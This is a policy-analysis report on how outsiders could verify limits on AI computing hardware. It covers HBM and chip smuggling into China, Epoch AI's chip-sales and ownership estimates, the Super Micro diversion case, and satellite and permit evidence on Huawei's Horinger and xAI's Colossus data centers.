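When revenue returned to normal, Patel and colleagues concluded that the scheme had stopped. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a later investigation by The Information into a very similar scheme. One smuggler's design firm reportedly makes processors too weak for data centers. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to them, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car trunks. The sources are anonymous and give no volumes, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with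 export rules. If the report is right, checking distributors' revenue is a weak safeguard, because smugglers can use private companies that don't publish their finances.

Teardowns can identify the memory regardless of how it reached Huawei. Bloomberg Law reports that the 910Cs TechInsights opened contained an older generation of HBM, which is consistent with a stockpile from 2024. According to GMX, SK Hynix says it ended all business with Huawei in 2020, which could be true if intermediaries bought the memory. Huawei now sells accelerators with its own brand of HBM and does not name the manufacturer, but opening a few 950DTs would probably reveal it.

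### Packaging plants compared with fabs

Packaging is harder to monitor from outside than fabrication. A chipmaker needs lithography machines that very few companies can supply, while most of the tools for bonding dies together are outside the US export controls, according to Epoch AI. China also has large packaging companies with decades of experience, such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. A satellite image could show that JCET had put up a new building, but not whether the workers inside were assembling Ascends or phone chips. Watching traffic would not help either, because Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 averages about 4,100 accelerators a day, which would fit in a delivery van.

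Toolmakers' accounts give a rough idea of investment. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of advanced bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei plans to use advanced bonding in phone processors for several years before using it in Ascend chips, so these sales are a poor guide to current Ascend output. EV Group, which makes another important type of bonding machine, is private and publishes no accounts.

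If inspectors could enter the plants, packaging would be a better place to count than the fab. At a fab they have to estimate the number of accelerators from wafer counts and uncertain yields, while at a packaging plant they can count finished accelerators and record their serial numbers. They could also compare the HBM delivered with the HBM in finished products. They would need to track failed packages as carefully as rejected dies at a fab. At an 80% yield, a plant that makes 1 million working 910Cs also produces 250,000 defective ones containing 2 million HBM stacks, and workers could salvage some of that memory for undeclared accelerators.

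Inspectors would still have to find every packaging plant, and checking the HBM supply can help them detect any they have missed. This check is easiest while Huawei depends on foreign memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix could be required to report their sales. It becomes harder as CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will use less than 9% of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026. CXMT can make more by converting ordinary memory lines, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese memory fabs to see how many wafers go into HBM.

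## Sale and shipment: accounting for AI chips

Nobody publishes a list of the world's AI chips and their owners. Epoch AI has tried to compile one by estimating how many chips each designer has sold and then who bought them. Its sources are mostly company accounts, executives' comments to investors and press reports, so the result is a fair test of what outsiders can learn about chip sales without anyone's consent.

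### How revenue becomes a chip count

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, but it reports its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates unit sales by splitting that revenue among Nvidia's chip models and dividing each model's share by an estimated average price. The price estimates are a weak point. For an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, Epoch uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000.

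Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check Epoch's estimates. Through October 2025, excluding sales to China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its total is within 3% of Nvidia's, which is very good for an estimate made from accounts. But it undercounts Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so its total in H100-equivalents is about 850,000 too low. Slower Blackwell models, which Epoch does not count separately, may explain part of the gap.

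Other designers disclose less. For Google's TPU chips, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production, and estimates a price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's margin. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* rates the Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and those for Amazon's chips as the least reliable.

Epoch then estimates who owns the chips, using vendors' disclosures, buyers' capital spending and reports of large purchases. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). When OpenAI or Anthropic rents chips, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's.

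### Chips or H100-equivalents?

In their July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten split the roughly 4.5 million chips without a named owner into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million attributed to others. These numbers, like their world total of 20.2 million, are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch estimates that Google has 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch also puts China's share at just over 5%, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million.

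Anyone who has to find the hardware needs to know how many physical chips there are, which can't be worked out from a total in H100-equivalents alone. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 Blackwell chips or more than 3 million A100s, an older Nvidia model.

The figures also describe the end of 2025 and are now badly out of date. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and new capacity is doubling about every nine months. If the total has grown at the same rate, it is now well over 40 million.

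### How large could a secret cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten reason that a secret cluster cannot be larger than the stock of chips without a known owner. They expect further tracing to reduce that stock to on the order of a million H100-equivalents. Even if this limit is right, it is loose, because a million H100-equivalents is more than xAI, a leading American AI developer, had at the end of 2025.

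The limit may be too high because no single party is likely to control the whole remainder. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed AI projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. The largest of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 MW of data center capacity, enough for roughly 600,000 H100s. Some of the remaining chips are also still in transit or waiting to be installed.

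There are stronger reasons to think the limit is too low. Epoch has not traced individual chips to their owners, and it does not track which country the chips are in. If a named owner or its government were the violator, the secret cluster could consist entirely of chips that count as traced. Owners' names can also be misleading. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced Nvidia chips to firms in Southeast Asia, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports.

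The subtraction is also very sensitive to errors, because a 5% error in the total is as large as the limit. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records one such error. Until April 15, Epoch did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. If Koopmanschap and Barten took their data before the correction, the true remainder was about 3.5 million. Epoch also leaves out unsold inventory, which would shift the limit in the opposite direction.

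An ordinary audit finds missing stock by comparing two independent counts. Epoch mostly has only one count, because it estimates many owners' holdings as shares of total sales. If it undercounted sales, it would also undercount those holdings, and no discrepancy would appear. A treaty would need chipmakers and chip owners to report separately.

### Smuggled chips

When a chip is smuggled, the ledger lists the wrong owner but usually still counts the chip. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that builds servers, so the total already includes chips that are smuggled later.

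Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch combined two methods. The first adds up publicly alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells.

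The first method depends heavily on how much goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the alleged total.

The second method follows work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk has published another estimate.

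| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they only weakly confirm one another because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

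Another check is to estimate how many chips China needs for the work its AI companies do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that the fleet is only 20% utilized, which raises the total to 2.8 million. At 30% utilization, the total would be under 1.9 million, close to the sum of Epoch's figures for legal and smuggled chips. This method cannot reveal a modest amount of smuggling because nobody outside China knows the utilization rate well enough.

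Smuggling may be falling in 2026. The Substrate's *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* forecasts that China will acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. It expects about 60% to be H200s imported legally and 25% to be Huawei Ascends. The remaining 15%, about 120,000 H100-equivalents, covers both smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000.

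### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged company co-founder Wally Liaw and two other people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, starting around October 2023. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them, contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say the third defendant is at large.

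Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that could not use so many, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment identifies only $510 million worth as having arrived there. Epoch estimates that the full $2.5 billion worth of servers would contain about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

The public accounts do not explain what first exposed the scheme. Epoch notes that the Commerce Department stopped Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, but does not say what prompted the decision. Customs records, company filings or an informant could have alerted the department.

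An inspector who only counts servers and reads labels would probably have missed two alleged deceptions described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the team saw nonworking dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. A recording captured them doing it.

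A more useful check compares the number of chips imported with the number found on site. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centers, according to reporting that Epoch cites. The gap of about 50,000, which neither count would reveal alone, does not prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

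Company filings also contained warning signs. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, no customers and no experience of running data centers, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers could ship to it without a license because it was formally a Singaporean company. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Huang did not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

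### Why trade data mislead

A customer's billing address may not show where its chips were shipped. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, or about $23.7 billion, to Singapore because customers were billed there. Shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. An analyst who assumed that the $23.7 billion bought H100s for use in Singapore would have wrongly estimated that there were more than 800,000 of them there.

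Customs records track physical shipments, but their categories are much too broad to isolate AI chips. Analysts often use code 854231, which covers processors and controllers of every kind. Global imports under it were worth $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware over almost the same period was $38.9 billion, and much of that hardware crossed borders inside servers, under different codes.

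Exporters do not have to state how many AI chips a shipment of servers contains. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. If these were all racks of 72 Blackwell chips, at SemiAnalysis's price of about $3.3 million per rack, they contained about 41,000 chips. They contained about 79,000 if they were all eight-chip H100 servers at $190,000 each, and none if they were all ordinary servers.

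Re-exports add to the confusion because each country on the route records the same chips again. The investigators AEOW/INPACT (2025) traced A100s that Nvidia's Singapore branch had supplied to Vietnam through Taiwan and that then went to a company in Suzhou, China. The seller's address, the shipping point and the first destination were in three different places outside China.

Individual shipment records can prove that diversion happens, but they reveal very little of it. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works with public records, found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment.

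Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can point to smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion in smuggled chips. But this comparison works because selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them. If China had agreed to limit its own computing power and wanted to cheat, it could falsify its import figures.

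### A registry of chips

A registry would replace most of these inferences with a record of each chip. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. They describe a system that tracks every new AI chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data center, and blocks transfers anywhere else by default. Inspectors could then look for particular chips instead of estimating a national total from revenue.

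The Super Micro case suggests that the registry would have to use an identifier stored inside the chip, because a sticker can be moved with a hair dryer. Chips that report their own location would make registry entries easier to check. Inspectors would also need to follow up on chips that owners report as broken or scrapped.

A registry of AI chips is much easier to build for new chips than for those already sold. Most new chips pass through a few fabs and packaging plants, where inspectors can register them before they disperse. The main exception is a state that makes its own chips and keeps inspectors out. For older chips, the registry would have to start from declarations by current owners, and those with something to hide are the least likely to declare honestly. Sellers' records would help, but they may identify only the first customer. McGuire wants US investigators to work with Nvidia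 and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers, which is essentially an attempt to reconstruct the registry after the chips have been sold.

Since November 2026, the US government has required licenses to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. A license application records the intended buyer, but it does not establish where the chips are a year later.

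Chips that exist when a registry opens become less important as production grows. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, they will be a quarter of the total a year and a half later. If an agreement stopped production, new chips would no longer dilute the old ones, and the unregistered chips would remain usable for years, since Epoch puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s. A million unregistered H100-equivalents would be enough to build 62,500 clusters of that size.

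## Construction: Huawei's Horinger data center seen from orbit

A smuggler can carry one chip in a suitcase, but a hundred thousand chips need large buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply, which satellites can photograph. Checking the images is harder in China, where outsiders have few public documents to compare them with. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows it from October 2023, when workers began clearing land, to August 2026, when three buildings appeared to be running. Epoch estimated that the site then had 170 MW of IT power (the electricity its computers use, excluding cooling) and a computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

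### From cleared land to running computers

Huawei did not hide the site. Land clearing followed an official ceremony and started in three zones at once: West, North and South. These are the main entries in Epoch AI's record:

| Date | Evidence | Conclusion | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | Construction has begun | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 complete from outside, Building 4 missing several cooling towers, shells of Buildings 2 and 5 going up | Nothing running yet | 0 |
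| June 11, 2025 | Signs of motion on some of Building 1's cooling fans | Building 1 running | 42 MW |
| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1, none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it | Building 4 not yet at full capacity | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Signs of fan motion at Building 4, cars parked in front | Building 4 running | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Signs of fan motion at Building 5 | Building 5 running | 170 MW |

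A data center needs finished walls and roofs before it can operate, but they don't show that it is running, so most of the evidence comes from the other clues. Fan motion is visible because many imaging satellites record each color at a slightly different moment. The blades turn between those moments, leaving colored ghost images in the picture.

An evaporative cooling tower gives off warm, damp air, which condenses into a visible plume when the air outside is cold enough. The lack of a plume on a hot day would therefore mean little. On March 5, Building 1 had a plume and Building 4 did not, and this difference was informative because both buildings were in the same weather.

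Parked cars are the weakest clue. The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles indicate only that staff are on site, and the cars could belong to construction workers. Even moving fans can mislead. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes an image in which colored ghosts also appeared on a few fans, but Epoch still counted the site's power as zero because construction equipment and unfinished ground remained. Technicians may have been testing the fans.

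The gaps between images limit how precise the dates can be. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger, and its record has no entry between June 2025 and March 2026. Building 4 could have reached full operation anytime between March 5 and May 12, and Building 5 between May 12 and August 18. A government with its own satellites could take images far more often.

Building 2 looked complete in June 2026 but still had construction equipment around it. Epoch also had a later local government announcement that the building had passed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch assumes that this refers to the structure, allows three more months for installing servers, and expects Building 2 to start running around December 22, which would bring the site to 216 MW.

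About 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first building starting operation. That would have given another state plenty of time to notice the project and ask about it, although for much of that period nobody could have told from the images what kind of data center it would be.

### Recognizing an AI data center

Horinger's North zone shows how much identifying AI buildings from orbit depends on their cooling equipment. The buildings there look nearly identical to those in the other two zones, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) leaves them out of the total. In an August 2026 image, one North building has three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no discernible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the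 industry average, so the North buildings probably could not keep many of them cool.

Huawei could still add cooling later. Cottier and Bye note only that the equipment had not changed for at least six months. Heavy cooling in the West and South zones doesn't prove that those buildings are for AI, so Cottier and Bye turn to Huawei's documentation. It indicates that the campus has "hypernode" servers, designed mainly for training large models and running them for users. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to have other kinds of customers as well.

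Analysts look for backup generators and a substation as well as cooling equipment. They can date land clearing and new roofs with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite, whose pixels each cover ten meters of ground. Identifying the three features takes sharper images, with pixels of 50 centimeters or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that resolution, backup generators appear as evenly spaced rows of thin rectangles without fans. The fans on cooling towers are several feet across and fairly easy to see. Air-cooled chillers have smaller fans, which analysts can count reliably only in images with pixels smaller than about 30 centimeters.

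A substation's appearance varies by country. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and cables. In China, a rectangular building often covers it, and Epoch AI notes that the cables coming out are then the only sign that it is a substation. No single feature is conclusive. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, and a substation next to a data center may supply a different customer.

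### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a data center's IT power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used them to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The cooling overhead corrects for other sources of heat, such as power supplies and lighting.

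For the seven two-fan towers at Google's Omaha building, the model's result of 210.5 MW works out at about 30 MW per tower, or 15 MW per fan. The permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", and each ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The estimate from the image was thus only about 0.6% too low, but this comparison tests the cooling capacity, not the IT power. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site at its peak draws 1.2 times its IT power in total, and the cooling overhead should be smaller than that, so the formula implies at least 175 MW of IT power for the building. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives only about 79 MW for each building at the site. Google may have installed spare towers, or extra cooling for more powerful chips later, and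 neither would look different from above.

The model has performed reasonably well at other sites. Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power, for example from a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference data. More broadly, Epoch judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

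If that holds for Horinger, the true figure behind the 170 MW estimate could be anywhere from about 121 to 238 MW. If an agreement capped each site at 150 MW, the estimate would be a good reason to request an inspection, but it would not prove a violation.

The Horinger estimate combines satellite images with a reported occupancy rate. Cottier and Bye calculate that the cooling equipment on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's directory multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, which gives about 217 MW for the four. The 170 MW estimate for the three running buildings likewise implies cooling for about 224 MW. Huawei's AI buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than the district average, and satellite images can't show the racks inside.

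Counting buildings would be a poor substitute for counting cooling units because the buildings differ in power. Epoch attributes 83 MW to Building 5, almost as much as to Buildings 1 and 4 combined.

Converting the power estimate into a chip count adds more uncertainty, and the 90% range for the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye's main conclusion would hold even at the top of that range. They estimate that the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. If Horinger had 141,000 H100-equivalents, it would still have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

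Errors can be far larger when analysts misidentify the equipment, as Epoch's did at Microsoft's Fairwater data center. Their estimate of 1.5 gigawatts was obviously too high, but an error of 50% could easily have gone unnoticed.

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI does not apply its cooling model to these buildings, and it expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. An operator who wanted to avoid attention might accept that drawback and spread the chips over more buildings.

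### Permits and official notices

In the United States, analysts can often check an estimate against several documents. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, from sources including direct reports and its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits are particularly useful because they list the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to cover a site's peak demand, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup.

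Permits also describe planned buildings, which satellites can't photograph. But plans change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that public access to permits varies even within the United States because state and local disclosure laws differ.

Chinese sites offer much less. At Horinger, Epoch had Huawei's documentation, the district's occupancy rate and the notice about Building 2, which it used only to date the building's completion. It had even less for a site of about 221 MW, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) bases its power and computing estimates on satellite images, the cooling model and data about chips, without regulatory filings or company disclosures. VNET, the site's developer, has said that the campus is geared toward large language models,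 but Epoch can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. More satellite images are unlikely to show who owns them.

The lack of documents affects forecasts most. Epoch AI expects Horinger's Building 6 to start running in February 2028. It averaged an estimate of about two years from the start of the building's shell, based on earlier buildings, with one of 550 days, based on a similar building on Huawei's Wuhu campus. Workers had not started Building 3 by August 2026. One report suggests the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch has not confirmed this.

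### Ajman: an announcement that didn't match the images

Company announcements can fill some of these gaps, but they can be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists compared them with satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each and announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

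The next claim was less accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, according to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*. An image from April 3, 18 days before the press release, shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground to the east. In late August the eastern end still had exposed foundations. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by the term's ordinary meaning the announcement was months early.

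Khazna's schedule slipped too. It had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and EtihadWE, the utility that would supply most of the power, published the same date. EtihadWE's notice quoted Khazna's chief executive and probably just repeated the company's plan, so it is less useful as a second source than a utility's notice would normally be. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) described the data center as still under construction and expected it to open in the second half of 2026.

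Khazna exaggerated its progress, while a state breaking an agreement would want to understate its own. An analyst who knew the site's location could catch either from the same images.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that satellites cannot observe the chips, but replies that images are still valuable for checking construction independently and making broad estimates of capacity.

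The evidence from Horinger mostly supports Heim and Pilz on the chips. Cottier and Bye identified the site's chips as Ascend 910Cs and 910Bs by matching the dates when buildings opened with estimates of what Huawei was selling four months earlier. They estimate that the site uses about 105,000 910Cs, or 11% of those sold. This shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the buildings, but not that it installed them there.

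Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating a data center's power capacity from satellite images, but they were right that the images don't show how much power it uses. Analysts can estimate capacity by counting cooling fans, but they can't see how fast the fans are turning. According to Epoch AI, data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, and a site at either end of that range could look the same from above.

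Thermal images might help. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying data centers with HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can map heat at 3.5-meter resolution. It also suggests photographing the building before the roof goes on, when the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. That requires knowing about the site by then.

### How much of the world's computing Epoch has found

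According to an estimate from December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity. The figure is uncertain partly because Epoch takes the world total from its own estimates of chip sales.

Older papers may give a much lower figure because the database has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 large data centers, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world total. Ten months later, in September 2026, the database had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI. The share rose because Epoch's staff examined more sites, including some outside the United States, not because satellites improved. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that they have to keep adding capacity quickly to maintain that share.

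Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest, so the missing 54% does not measure how much can be hidden from satellites. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

The 46% also doesn't measure what satellites can find unaided, because Epoch usually learns about a site from news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media, and only then studies the images. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times had reported construction there by the company. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Cottier and Bye did search China's main data center hubs broadly, and found only two sites likely to match or slightly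 exceed Horinger. But a state hiding a data center would have good reason to build it outside those hubs, where the chance of finding it would depend heavily on its size.

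## Power draw: the Colossus data centers in Memphis

Cooling equipment limits how much electricity a data center's computers can use, but analysts need evidence about the electricity itself to tell how much they are using. Outsiders have collected a lot of this evidence on Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now called SpaceXAI and part of SpaceX). Regulators, a utility, several research firms and the company's opponents have published figures for the data centers' power supply that often disagree.

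### Three quantities measured in megawatts

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. The largest is usually the power a site could receive from the grid and its own generators. The IT power is what its computers could use if they all ran at full capacity. The power the site uses at a given hour may be well below both.

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, finds that the site can get 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from 12 gas turbines, for a total of 498 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its IT power at 340 MW. Cooling and other overhead account for part of the difference, and some of the supply is probably spare.

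| Quantity | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power the site could receive | About 500 MW | About 1,300 MW in May 2026 | Substations, utility documents, turbine counts, permits |
| Power its computers could use | 340 MW | 946 MW | Cooling equipment, disclosed chip counts |
| Power used at a given hour | No public figure | No public figure | Electricity and gas meters, with thermal images as a partial substitute |

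Even specialists can use these terms loosely. Epoch AI's overview of data centers describes Colossus 2 as "drawing" 1,246 MW, but that figure is an estimate of its IT power, not a measurement of its consumption. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from November, gives 946 MW as the power the site can already draw.

### What the utility knew about Colossus 1

The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was unusually open about the site. In July 2024 it marked two substations on a satellite image, one with a capacity of 8 MW and a future one with 150 MW. Later images show a third substation about as large as the second, so the Federation of American Scientists infers that it adds roughly another 150 MW. MLGW's May 2025 announcement that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more supports this estimate.

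But an analyst who relied only on the utility's figures would have badly underestimated the site's power draw. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 already had 200,000 chips and 278 MW of IT power in February 2025. To run all the chips at full power, xAI needed at least 128 MW from other sources, plus power for cooling.

xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. An aerial photograph taken on March 31, 2025, for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 turbines. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

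SELC also released thermal images, because ordinary photographs don't show whether a turbine is running. In the thermal images, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. This is much better evidence of use than a turbine count, but it covers only one moment and doesn't show how much electricity each turbine was producing.

A foreign government could not simply have chartered a plane over Memphis, but it could have counted the turbines from a satellite, as the Federation points out. Detecting their heat from orbit is harder. A trailer-mounted turbine would cover only a few pixels even in an image from HotSat-2, though that may be enough to tell a hot turbine from a cold one. The Federation expects that HotSat-2 could also detect heat from chillers, substations, and the walls and roofs of data halls, but this needs testing at a site where the operator discloses the actual load.

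Utility schedules can also mislead analysts about dates. In September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Colossus 1's IT power from 340 to 268 MW, because workers had removed some chillers and the third substation did not appear to be connected. It restored the higher figure starting November 7, when the substation was scheduled to be supplying the building. The next image in Epoch's record, from February 2026, shows the cables in place, so the site could have regained full power weeks before or after November 7.

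### How many turbines were in Southaven?

Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026, according to Cleanview. Its electricity came from a former Duke Energy power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes that the Greater Memphis Chamber had promised that no turbines would be sited in Memphis for the project, and none were. A search of Tennessee's air permits would have missed the plant because it is in Mississippi, although power lines connect it to the data center.

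In 2025, lists of xAI's equipment from legal disclosures matched SemiAnalysis's outside count of 12 turbines at Colossus 1 and seven large ones in Southaven, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*.

The turbine counts diverged the next year. In April 2026, SELC and two other groups sued over what they believed were 33 unpermitted turbines in Southaven. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that the regulator's emails also gave 59, about twice the number xAI had admitted. By the end of that month, the company had agreed to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines by 2027, according to Nguyen (2026) in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility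 by 2027*.

The counts differ partly because xAI kept installing turbines while people were counting them. Cleanview's timeline lists 27 turbines in late 2025 and 19 more between March and May. That total of 46 matches the regulator's count but is 13 short of the 59 in the images. Cleanview estimates that the 59 turbines had a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, or about 22 MW each, so the 13 missing from the regulator's count could generate nearly 290 MW. That is more than enough to run Huawei's three operating buildings at Horinger.

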